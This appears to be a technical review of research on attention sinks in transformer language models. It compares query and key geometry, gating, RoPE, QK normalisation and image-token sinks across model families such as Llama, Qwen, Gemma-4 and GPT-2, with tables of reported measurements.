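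Gates reduce attention sinks. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with a gate and one without. In the model without a gate, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers. By the end of training, the first token received 8.4% of the attention on average, compared with 1.3% in the gated model.

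In Sun and colleagues' experiments, giving each head its own gate that depended on the token's current vector lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4%. The share fell only to 41.3% with a gate that was the same for every input, and to 31.2% with one current-vector gate shared by all heads. This suggests that sinks mainly serve to turn individual heads up or down in response to the text.

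It is less certain that these changes also alter the clouds of queries and keys. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys in two dimensions on samples of 2,000 tokens. In models with ordinary attention, the queries gathered near the first token's key, and the other keys were on the far side. In models with gates or learned sinks, queries and keys were more spread out, and the first key had no special position. But the models were developed separately and differ in much more than their attention, and the comparison relies on how two-dimensional plots look.

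*ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) reports measurements for a similar set of models. The table shows how much attention the first token received and the cosine between its key and the mean of the other keys.

| Model | Type of attention | Attention to first token | Cosine of first key with mean key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 59% | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 28% | 0.34 |
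| Qwen3.5 9B | Gated | 3% | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Learned sink | 3% | 0.66 |

Llama, GPT-OSS and the gated Qwen model fit Fu and colleagues' description, but Qwen2.5 does not. Its first token receives a lot of attention even though that token's key is partly aligned with the average key. Averages over all layers may hide some of the pattern, because sinks in Qwen2.5 can be common in one layer and rare in the next.

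The same paper offers little support for the claim that key clouds spread out. The standard deviation of the keys' distances from their mean was 1.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 in GPT-OSS, and 1.6 and 2.3 in two gated Qwen models. This isn't a direct test, because it measures how much the distances vary rather than how large they are. The paper also has no measurements of where the queries lie.

The first token can still receive substantial attention in a model with a learned sink, as Fu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V4.

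### Does the sink push the clouds apart?

Fu and colleagues argue that the sink causes the separation. In their view, training has to move queries toward the first token's key and push the other keys away to keep attention on that token. Wertheimer and colleagues suggest that the separation comes first and leads to the sink. When a head's queries and keys lie far apart, a sink is easier to form than a default in which every token attends to itself. In this account, the separation must have another cause, such as the pressure for sharp attention that Godey and colleagues describe.

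The mathematics of training shows how a sink could produce the separation. Because softmax ignores equal shifts, the gradients for a query's logits add up to zero. A training step that raises the sink's logit must therefore lower the other logits by the same total amount. Suppose all queries equal $\mu_q$. Under plain gradient descent without RoPE, a step that moves attention from the ordinary keys to the sink changes the key matrix by

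$$\Delta W_K = \eta\,(x_s-\bar x)^{\top}\mu_q$$

where $x_s$ is the sink token's input vector, $\bar x$ is the average input of the ordinary tokens (weighted by how much attention each one loses), and $\eta$ is a small positive number.

Suppose all inputs have length 1, the sink's input is at right angles to the others, and the ordinary inputs share a component that holds 30% of their squared length, close to the share measured for input vectors in Llama 3. The step then moves the sink key by $\eta\mu_q$ toward the queries and the average ordinary key by $0.3\,\eta\mu_q$ away from them. This matches the trained models described earlier, where sink keys usually point partly toward the queries and most other keys point away.

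The calculation also applies to any other token that regularly gains attention. If the favored tokens' inputs lie further along the average input than those of the tokens losing attention, the mean key moves toward the queries instead. That could explain the drift in the same direction in MultiBERT's early layers. Real training uses optimisers that rescale each weight's update, so the calculation shows that a sink can push the clouds apart, but not that it does in practice.

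The pressure for sharp attention explains the separation less well. It favors a longer mean query, but without RoPE it doesn't explain why the keys would move to the opposite side. This objection is weaker with RoPE, because the position of the key cloud then matters.

Evidence from GPT-2 also suggests that sinks depend on a direction shared by the queries. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the sink relied on the learned bias added to every query, the way the first layer processes position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or relocated the sink. This supports the half of Wertheimer and colleagues' account in which the sink depends on an arrangement of the queries, but it doesn't establish which came first in training. Other models also form sinks without a query bias.

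The two accounts could both be partly right. Queries may first drift in a shared direction because this lets a head favor certain keys. A token that can draw attention from all of these queries could then become the sink, and further training could push the other keys away from the queries. This order would fit the late start of the opposite drift in one MultiBERT head, but Godey and colleagues didn't track sinks, and Kim and colleagues didn't track the mean queries and keys.

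Measuring both in the same training run would be a much better test. Kim and colleagues already have checkpoints of matching models with and without a gate. If the mean query and mean key move to opposite sides only in the model without a gate, the sink is probably responsible. If they do so in both models, the separation must have another cause. A gate could affect the clouds in other ways, so examining the models that Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions late in the text would also help. One of those models had no gate, yet only 1.2% of its heads had a sink.

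## Which model families show this geometry

Descriptions of this geometry often combine four claims: a head's queries and keys each form a tight cloud, the two clouds lie apart, the average dot product between queries and keys is negative, and the sink key is short. Some of these can be true of a model without the others. Two tight clouds can lie in the same place, and distant clouds can have perpendicular means, which makes the average dot product zero. The average can be negative even if both clouds are loose, because it depends only on their means. The sink is a single key, and its length doesn't depend on where the other keys lie.

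Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models (VLMs) in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) sorted text models into three groups by where their attention sinks lie, in *What are you sinking?*

### The four claims, model by model

"Unmeasured" in this table means that none of the studies discussed so far reports the quantity.

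| Model | Tight clouds | Clouds apart | Negative mean product | Short sink key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Shown: cosines within clouds, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: silhouette score, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: query-key cosine, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: key length, Wertheimer and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | Shown: cosines within clouds, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: two-dimensional plots, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: query-key cosine, Wertheimer and colleagues | Reported for Gemma models, Ruscio and colleagues |
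| OLMo 7B | Shown: cosines within clouds, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: two-dimensional plots, Wertheimer and colleagues | Shown: query-key cosine, Wertheimer and colleagues | Unmeasured |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shown only in slash-dominant heads: first-direction share, Cheng and colleagues | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Qwen3 8B | Shown: mean resultant length, *TriAttention* | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Shown for image sinks: key length, Zhang and colleagues |
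| Mistral | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Shown for the image sink in Pixtral-12B: key length, Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma-4 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Contradicted for image sinks: key length, Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Shown: mean resultant length, *TriAttention* | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| GPT-2 | Unmeasured | Shown in some heads: joint plots, Yeh and colleagues | Shown only for one part of the product, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* | Unmeasured |
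| BERT | Unmeasured | Shown in some heads, contradicted in others: joint plots, Yeh and colleagues | Shown in the last layers, contradicted in the early ones: cosine of the means, Godey and colleagues | Unmeasured |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

Llama 3 8B is the only model for which a single study supports all four claims. The evidence for tight clouds covers the most families. The evidence for a negative product in models with RoPE comes mainly from Llama, plus one Gemma and one OLMo model. The largest gap in that evidence is Qwen. Qwen3's clouds are tight, but that doesn't show the product is negative, because the query and key clouds could still lie on the same side of the origin.

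### Compressed attention

DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token in the KV cache and computes every head's keys and values from it. Sharing this compressed vector across heads could in principle change how the keys cluster.

*TriAttention* also tested GLM-4.7-Flash, a model of this type from another developer, and found even tighter clouds than in Qwen3-8B. The mean resultant length was above 0.90 in 99.8% of GLM-4.7-Flash's 940 heads and above 0.95 in 96.6%. In Qwen3-8B, it was above 0.95 in 84.7% of heads.

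Tighter clouds made attention only slightly more predictable from distance. The correlation between the predicted curve and the real logits exceeded 0.7 in 23.1% of GLM's heads and 13.0% of Qwen's, but it exceeded 0.5 in about half of each model's heads. Latent attention applies RoPE only to a separate group of channels, and the paper doesn't specify whether its figures for GLM cover all channels or only that group. The paper also doesn't report where the query and key clouds lie relative to each other.

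### Image tokens that act as sinks

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and passes them, along with the text, to a language model called its backbone. Some image tokens receive a large share of attention regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues compared these tokens with the text sink, which is usually the first token of the prompt.

They used V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, with a box marking the relevant object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven of the ten models, sinks held between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest, and in the other three they held 12% or less.

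The backbone seems to matter more than the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder, but image sinks received 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3. The share also depends on model size. In Qwen3-VL, it was 12% in the 2B model, 73% in the 4B model and 66% in the 8B model.

To find out what distinguishes these tokens, the researchers compared several possible signs, including the length of the key, the length of the value and the direction of the key. Direction worked best. They measured it by the centred cosine

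$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_s-\bar k)}{\|k_j-\bar k\|\,\|k_s-\bar k\|}$$

where $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_s$ the text sink's key and $\bar k$ the average image key. The median for image sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the four models with full attention, and between 0.56 and 0.87 in the three Gemma-4 models. Ordinary image tokens had values near zero. In all seven models, a randomly chosen sink had a higher centred cosine than a randomly chosen other image token at least 99% of the time.

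Two short keys can have a centred cosine near 1 without pointing the same way, so a high value is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it appears. Suppose the average image key has length 10, the text sink's key and an image sink's key each have length 1, and all three are at right angles to one another. The centred cosine is still 100/101, or about 0.99, because subtracting the long average from either short key leaves almost the same vector.

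The ordinary cosine, which doesn't have this problem, separated sinks from other image tokens equally well in the full-attention models. The researchers also edited keys directly, on 20 images per model. In one experiment, they removed the component along the text sink's key from every image token key whose ordinary cosine with it exceeded 0.5. In another, they replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the text sink's key. The table shows the share of attention within the image that the edited tokens received.

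| Model | Aligned tokens, before | Sink direction removed | Random direction removed | Random tokens with the text sink's key | Random tokens with a random key of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 91% | 64% |

The image sinks in these models therefore share a direction with the text sink, and this direction attracts attention. This finding fits the constant-key account of sinks, in which different tokens end up with nearly the same key.

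In the four full-attention models, removing image sinks throughout the model changed accuracy by at most three percentage points and raised the text sink's share of the question's attention by 10 to 21 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image sinks take attention from the text sink. But softmax divides any freed weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to the weight they already have, so most of it would go to the text sink whichever tokens were removed.

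The value vectors are better evidence that image sinks do the same job as the text sink. In the full-attention models, the image sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image value vector and had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's. At their strongest layer, image sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

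### Do ordinary keys point away from the sink?

Pixtral-12B, which has a Mistral backbone, gave different results from the Qwen3 models. Removing the sink direction only halved its image sink's share of attention. Removing the same direction from random ordinary image tokens raised their share from zero to 56%, whereas doing so in Qwen3-VL-8B had no effect.

This happens because Pixtral's image keys point away from the text sink's key, with an average cosine of −0.59. (The paper calls this a centred cosine, but centring would make the average dot product zero, so it is almost certainly an ordinary one.) Removing the negative component is enough to turn an ordinary token into a sink, because it raises the key's logit. Wertheimer and colleagues propose the same mechanism for Llama 3, in which a logit near zero is the largest because the others are negative. The mechanism also explains why random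 keys did so well in Pixtral. A random key in many dimensions is nearly at a right angle to the sink direction, so it lacks the negative component that the other keys have.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary image keys have almost no component along the sink direction. The sinks receive the most attention because their own logits are high. If logits near zero were enough to draw that attention, the sinks should have kept much of it after the edit, unless what remained of their keys pointed away from the queries.

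Earlier sections described a similar difference between Llama 3.1 8B, where the average key points away from the first token's key, and Qwen2.5 7B, where it does not. Zhu and colleagues saw the same contrast between LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose backbone derives from Llama 2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results suggest that sinks in Llama and Mistral models depend heavily on the displacement of ordinary keys, while sinks in Qwen models depend more on the sink key itself. They do not establish that Qwen's average query-key product is positive, because keys can point away from the queries along directions unrelated to the sink.

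### Gemma-4 and sliding windows

Most Gemma-4 layers use a sliding window, so each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In the V\* prompts, the image is long enough that the text sink falls outside the question tokens' window. Gemma-4's image sinks appear in these sliding-window layers but not in its full-attention layers, where the question tokens can still attend to the text sink.

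These sinks also have value vectors of ordinary size, so a head that attends to them is still active. Their contribution to the attention output was 1 to 1.2 times as long as the whole output, which is possible because the other tokens' contributions partly cancelled it. Without the sinks, the output pointed in a very different direction. Its cosine with the original output was 0.67 in the 12B model and 0.02 in the smallest.

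Zhang and colleagues suggest that the image sinks replace the text sink. To test this, they reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention. The text before the image then received 37–49% of the question's attention. However, little of this went to the text sink, so the image tokens seem to replace the earlier text as a whole rather than one token. The smaller image was also coarser, which alone could have affected attention.

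The link between attention and the sink direction is also weaker in Gemma-4. In the two smaller models, many non-sink tokens had keys closer to the text sink's key than the sinks did. Those models also reuse keys from earlier layers, so the researchers compared keys that were not computed in the layer where they measured attention. Editing the aligned keys hardly reduced the strongest image token's share of attention within the image, which fell from 15% to 13% in the 12B model. In the first quarter of the layers, sinks had a centred cosine below 0.4. A token in Gemma-4 can evidently attract a lot of attention without having a key similar to the text sink's.

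Sliding windows should also limit the damage that RoPE does on long texts. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a query can't attend to a key further away than 1,024 tokens, however long the text is. Over that distance, the pair of channels in Llama 3 that turns by 90 degrees over 8,631 tokens would turn by at most 11 degrees. Slow rotation could not then bring distant keys into line with the queries, but the first token would still fall outside the window on long texts. None of these studies measures the query and key clouds separately for sliding-window and full-attention layers.

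### The GPT-2 circuit

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding instead of using RoPE. In each attention head, it also adds one learned bias vector to every query and another to every key. The query bias favors the same keys for every query and gives the queries a shared direction, even if the rest of each query varies freely.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces how this increases attention to the first token in the 124-million-parameter model. The first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) turns the first position's vector into a signal with extreme values in three channels. In most later layers, the key matrix maps these channels to a key that points along the query bias. The position signals of all other tokens produce keys that point away from the query bias.

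The paper tests each step by changing the model as it processes 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of each sample to the first token, across layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position's vector replaced by the second's | 1.7% |
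| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 3.5% |
| Same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 55.7% |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| All MLPs skipped | 28.3% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |
| Key weights for the three extreme channels set to zero | 36.7% |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 56.3% |

The sink depends almost entirely on the processed position signal and hardly at all on which word comes first. The query bias accounts for a little over half of the sink. The remaining queries may share a direction even without the bias, but the paper doesn't measure this.

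The arrangement resembles Llama 3's, with the first key, the sink, on the same side as the queries and the other keys on the opposite side. This is known only for the part of the query-key dot product that comes from the bias and the position signals. Without RoPE, adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the weights depend on how the first key differs from the others, not on whether the dot products are negative.

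The same circuit cannot explain sinks in general, because many models with sinks have no query bias, and sinks also form in models without MLPs or without position encoding. The paper suggests that in other models a constant feature in the input could serve the same role as the bias, which fits the earlier result that weight matrices can reproduce the effect of bias terms.

### What BERT adds

In BERT, where every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, the mean queries and keys drift in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones (see the previous section). Softmax attention therefore does not always produce opposing clouds of queries and keys.

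BERT differs from Llama in its mask, its position encoding and its training task, and any of these could be the reason. A causal model without RoPE would make a better comparison. GPT-2 is one, but the circuit study did not calculate the full average of its query-key products.

### Can a sink key be short under QK normalisation?

QK normalisation should matter most for the claim about short sink keys. Qwen3 uses it. In the usual form, the model rescales a head's raw key $x$ to a fixed length and then multiplies each channel by a learned factor:

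$$k=\gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d\,x}{\|x\|}$$

Here $\gamma$ holds one factor per channel and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. Queries receive the same treatment with their own factors.

If all factors were 1, every key in a head with 128 dimensions would have length √128, or 11.3, so a sink key could stand out only by its direction. With queries of the same length, the logit would be 11.3 times the cosine between query and key. For a logit gap of 8, the sink's cosine would have to be 0.71 higher than that of ordinary keys, for example 0.5 for the sink and −0.21 for the others.

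The learned factors $\gamma$ make short keys possible again. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 in two channels and 2 in the other 126. A key spread evenly over all channels then has length 22.5, while a key confined to the two weak channels has length 2.3. Sink keys are good candidates for this kind of shortening, since Sun and colleagues found that they typically occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions.

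The VLM study provides some evidence that image sinks have shorter keys than other image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both have Qwen3 backbones, an image sink's key was shorter than a random other image token's key 99% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 72% in Qwen3-VL-4B and between 49% and 68% in the Gemma-4 models. These percentages don't measure how much shorter the keys were.

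The text sink's key is probably short in the first two models too, because it points in nearly the same direction as the image sinks' keys. Under this kind of normalisation, a key's direction before rotation determines its length. None of these studies tests this directly, which would mean comparing the text sink's key with other keys in the same head and reporting the learned factors.

Qwen3 has tight clouds even though it uses QK normalisation. The normalisation makes the clouds easier to interpret, because keys that share a direction must also have similar lengths and so lie close together. In a model without it, keys with a cosine near 1 can still differ greatly in length.

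### Partial rotation, no rotation and learned sinks

If RoPE rotates only some channels, the position of the keys relative to the origin has no effect in the unrotated ones. A head could put the shared parts of its queries and keys there without creating unwanted preferences for certain distances. If the negative product exists because of RoPE, it should be concentrated in the rotated channels.

Wertheimer and colleagues found that queries and keys form separate clouds in their own 1-billion-parameter model, which uses rotation in half of its channels. They did not report results for the rotated and unrotated halves separately, so their result shows that separation doesn't require rotation in every channel, but not whether rotation contributes to it.

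A model with no position encoding would be a cleaner test. Its key clouds could lie anywhere without affecting attention, so RoPE could not favor either sign. If most heads still had a negative product, something other than RoPE would have to be the cause, such as the sink. Kimi K3 is a large model of this kind, but none of these studies examines its queries and keys.

Learned sink logits, as in GPT-OSS, should weaken the pressure for separation, as explained in the previous section. The direct evidence from GPT-OSS is limited to Fu and colleagues' plots and the direction of its first key. Its queries may still share a direction. *TriAttention*, which scores keys with a mean query computed in advance, solved 59.2% of the 2024 AIME problems with GPT-OSS 20B and a small cache, compared with 69.2% for the full cache and 49.6% and 48.3% for the two methods based on recent attention. A mean query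 would be of little use if the queries pointed in all directions, although part of the score depends only on lengths. None of these studies reports the values of the learned sink logits.

### Three kinds of reference frame

Ruscio and colleagues offer a different way to compare families. They argue that sinks give a model fixed points against which it can compare tokens, like the origin of a coordinate system, and they call such an arrangement a reference frame. They count a token as a sink if its attention weight is in the top tenth for at least 30% to 50% of the tokens attending to it. The scheme has three types:

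| Type | Sinks | Models | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | First token, with 30–40% of attention | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral v0.1, Gemma | Standard RoPE |
| Distributed | Several tokens, with 10–15% each | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | RoPE with reduced angles |
| Bidirectional | First token in early layers, last token in deeper ones | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | Learned position vectors |

The text sinks in the VLM study fit this scheme only partly. Qwen3 and Mistral backbones had a single dominant sink at the first token, which received 65% to 77% of the question's attention in Qwen3 and 49% in Mistral. But InternVL3-8B, which has a Qwen2.5 backbone, also had a single dominant sink, a line break in the system prompt that received 62%. The Gemma-4 models' text sink received only 10% to 22%, even in full-attention layers. By these figures, Qwen2.5 looks centralised and Gemma-4 looks closer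 to distributed, the reverse of the scheme.

The comparison isn't exact because the VLM study used models with further training on images and measured attention only from the question. Gemma-4 is also a newer design than the Gemma models in the scheme. Qwen2.5's sink may move with the prompt format, and averaging over different prompts would then make one strong sink look like several weak ones.

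The proposed causes are less convincing than the categories. Ruscio and colleagues argue that standard RoPE favors the first token because its rotation angle is zero. But logits under RoPE depend on position only through the distance between tokens, so starting the count at position 100 would not change them. Reducing all angles by the same factor also leaves the first token's angle at zero, so by this argument the first token should keep its advantage in Qwen2.5.

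GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with the third category because, like BERT, it has learned position vectors, yet its attention sink is the first token throughout the layers studied. The causal mask is a simpler explanation for the difference, since earlier tokens in GPT-2 cannot attend to the last one.

The scheme also doesn't predict the four claims about geometry. Its centralised group includes the models with the best evidence for opposing clouds, and the paper describes the sink key in this group as short and well aligned with the queries, which fits the combined account given earlier. The paper explains the short key as a way to keep the sink from dominating the head's output. That can't be right, because the output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the key affects only the weights. For Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, the scheme doesn't predict whether the average query-key product is negative.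 In BERT, the sink moves from the first token to the last with depth, and the drift of the clouds also changes. The two changes may be related, but neither study measured both.

### How representative the models are

Most of the direct measurements come from open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers can't inspect the queries and keys of closed models. Size could matter, because image sinks were much weaker in the 2B models than in larger models from the same families, but this comparison depends on the images used. Qwen3-VL-2B fell below the researchers' 15% threshold for having image sinks when tested on V\*, but exceeded it on two other sets of images, with 17% and 20%.

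Newer designs also have fewer full-attention layers where this geometry could matter. Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) note in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* that hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 use full attention in a quarter of their layers or fewer. The 4-billion-parameter version uses it in 8 of its 32 layers. Only these layers give the model exact access to distant text, so their heads may function differently from those in an ordinary transformer, and results from Llama 3 may not apply to them.

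The range of texts is also narrow. Wertheimer and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles, and the GPT-2 samples were 40 tokens long. This probably matters little for cluster tightness, which hardly changed between mathematics, code and chat in Qwen3-8B. But nobody has made the same comparison for the sign of the average dot product.

Averages over heads are a more serious limitation. An average query-key cosine of −0.1 could mean that every head is slightly negative, or that three quarters of the heads are at −0.2 and one quarter at +0.2. Godey and colleagues found that keys lie opposite the queries in the vast majority of heads, which makes an even split unlikely in the models they tested but implies that there are exceptions. For Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, the published averages don't show how many heads are exceptions or which layers they are in.
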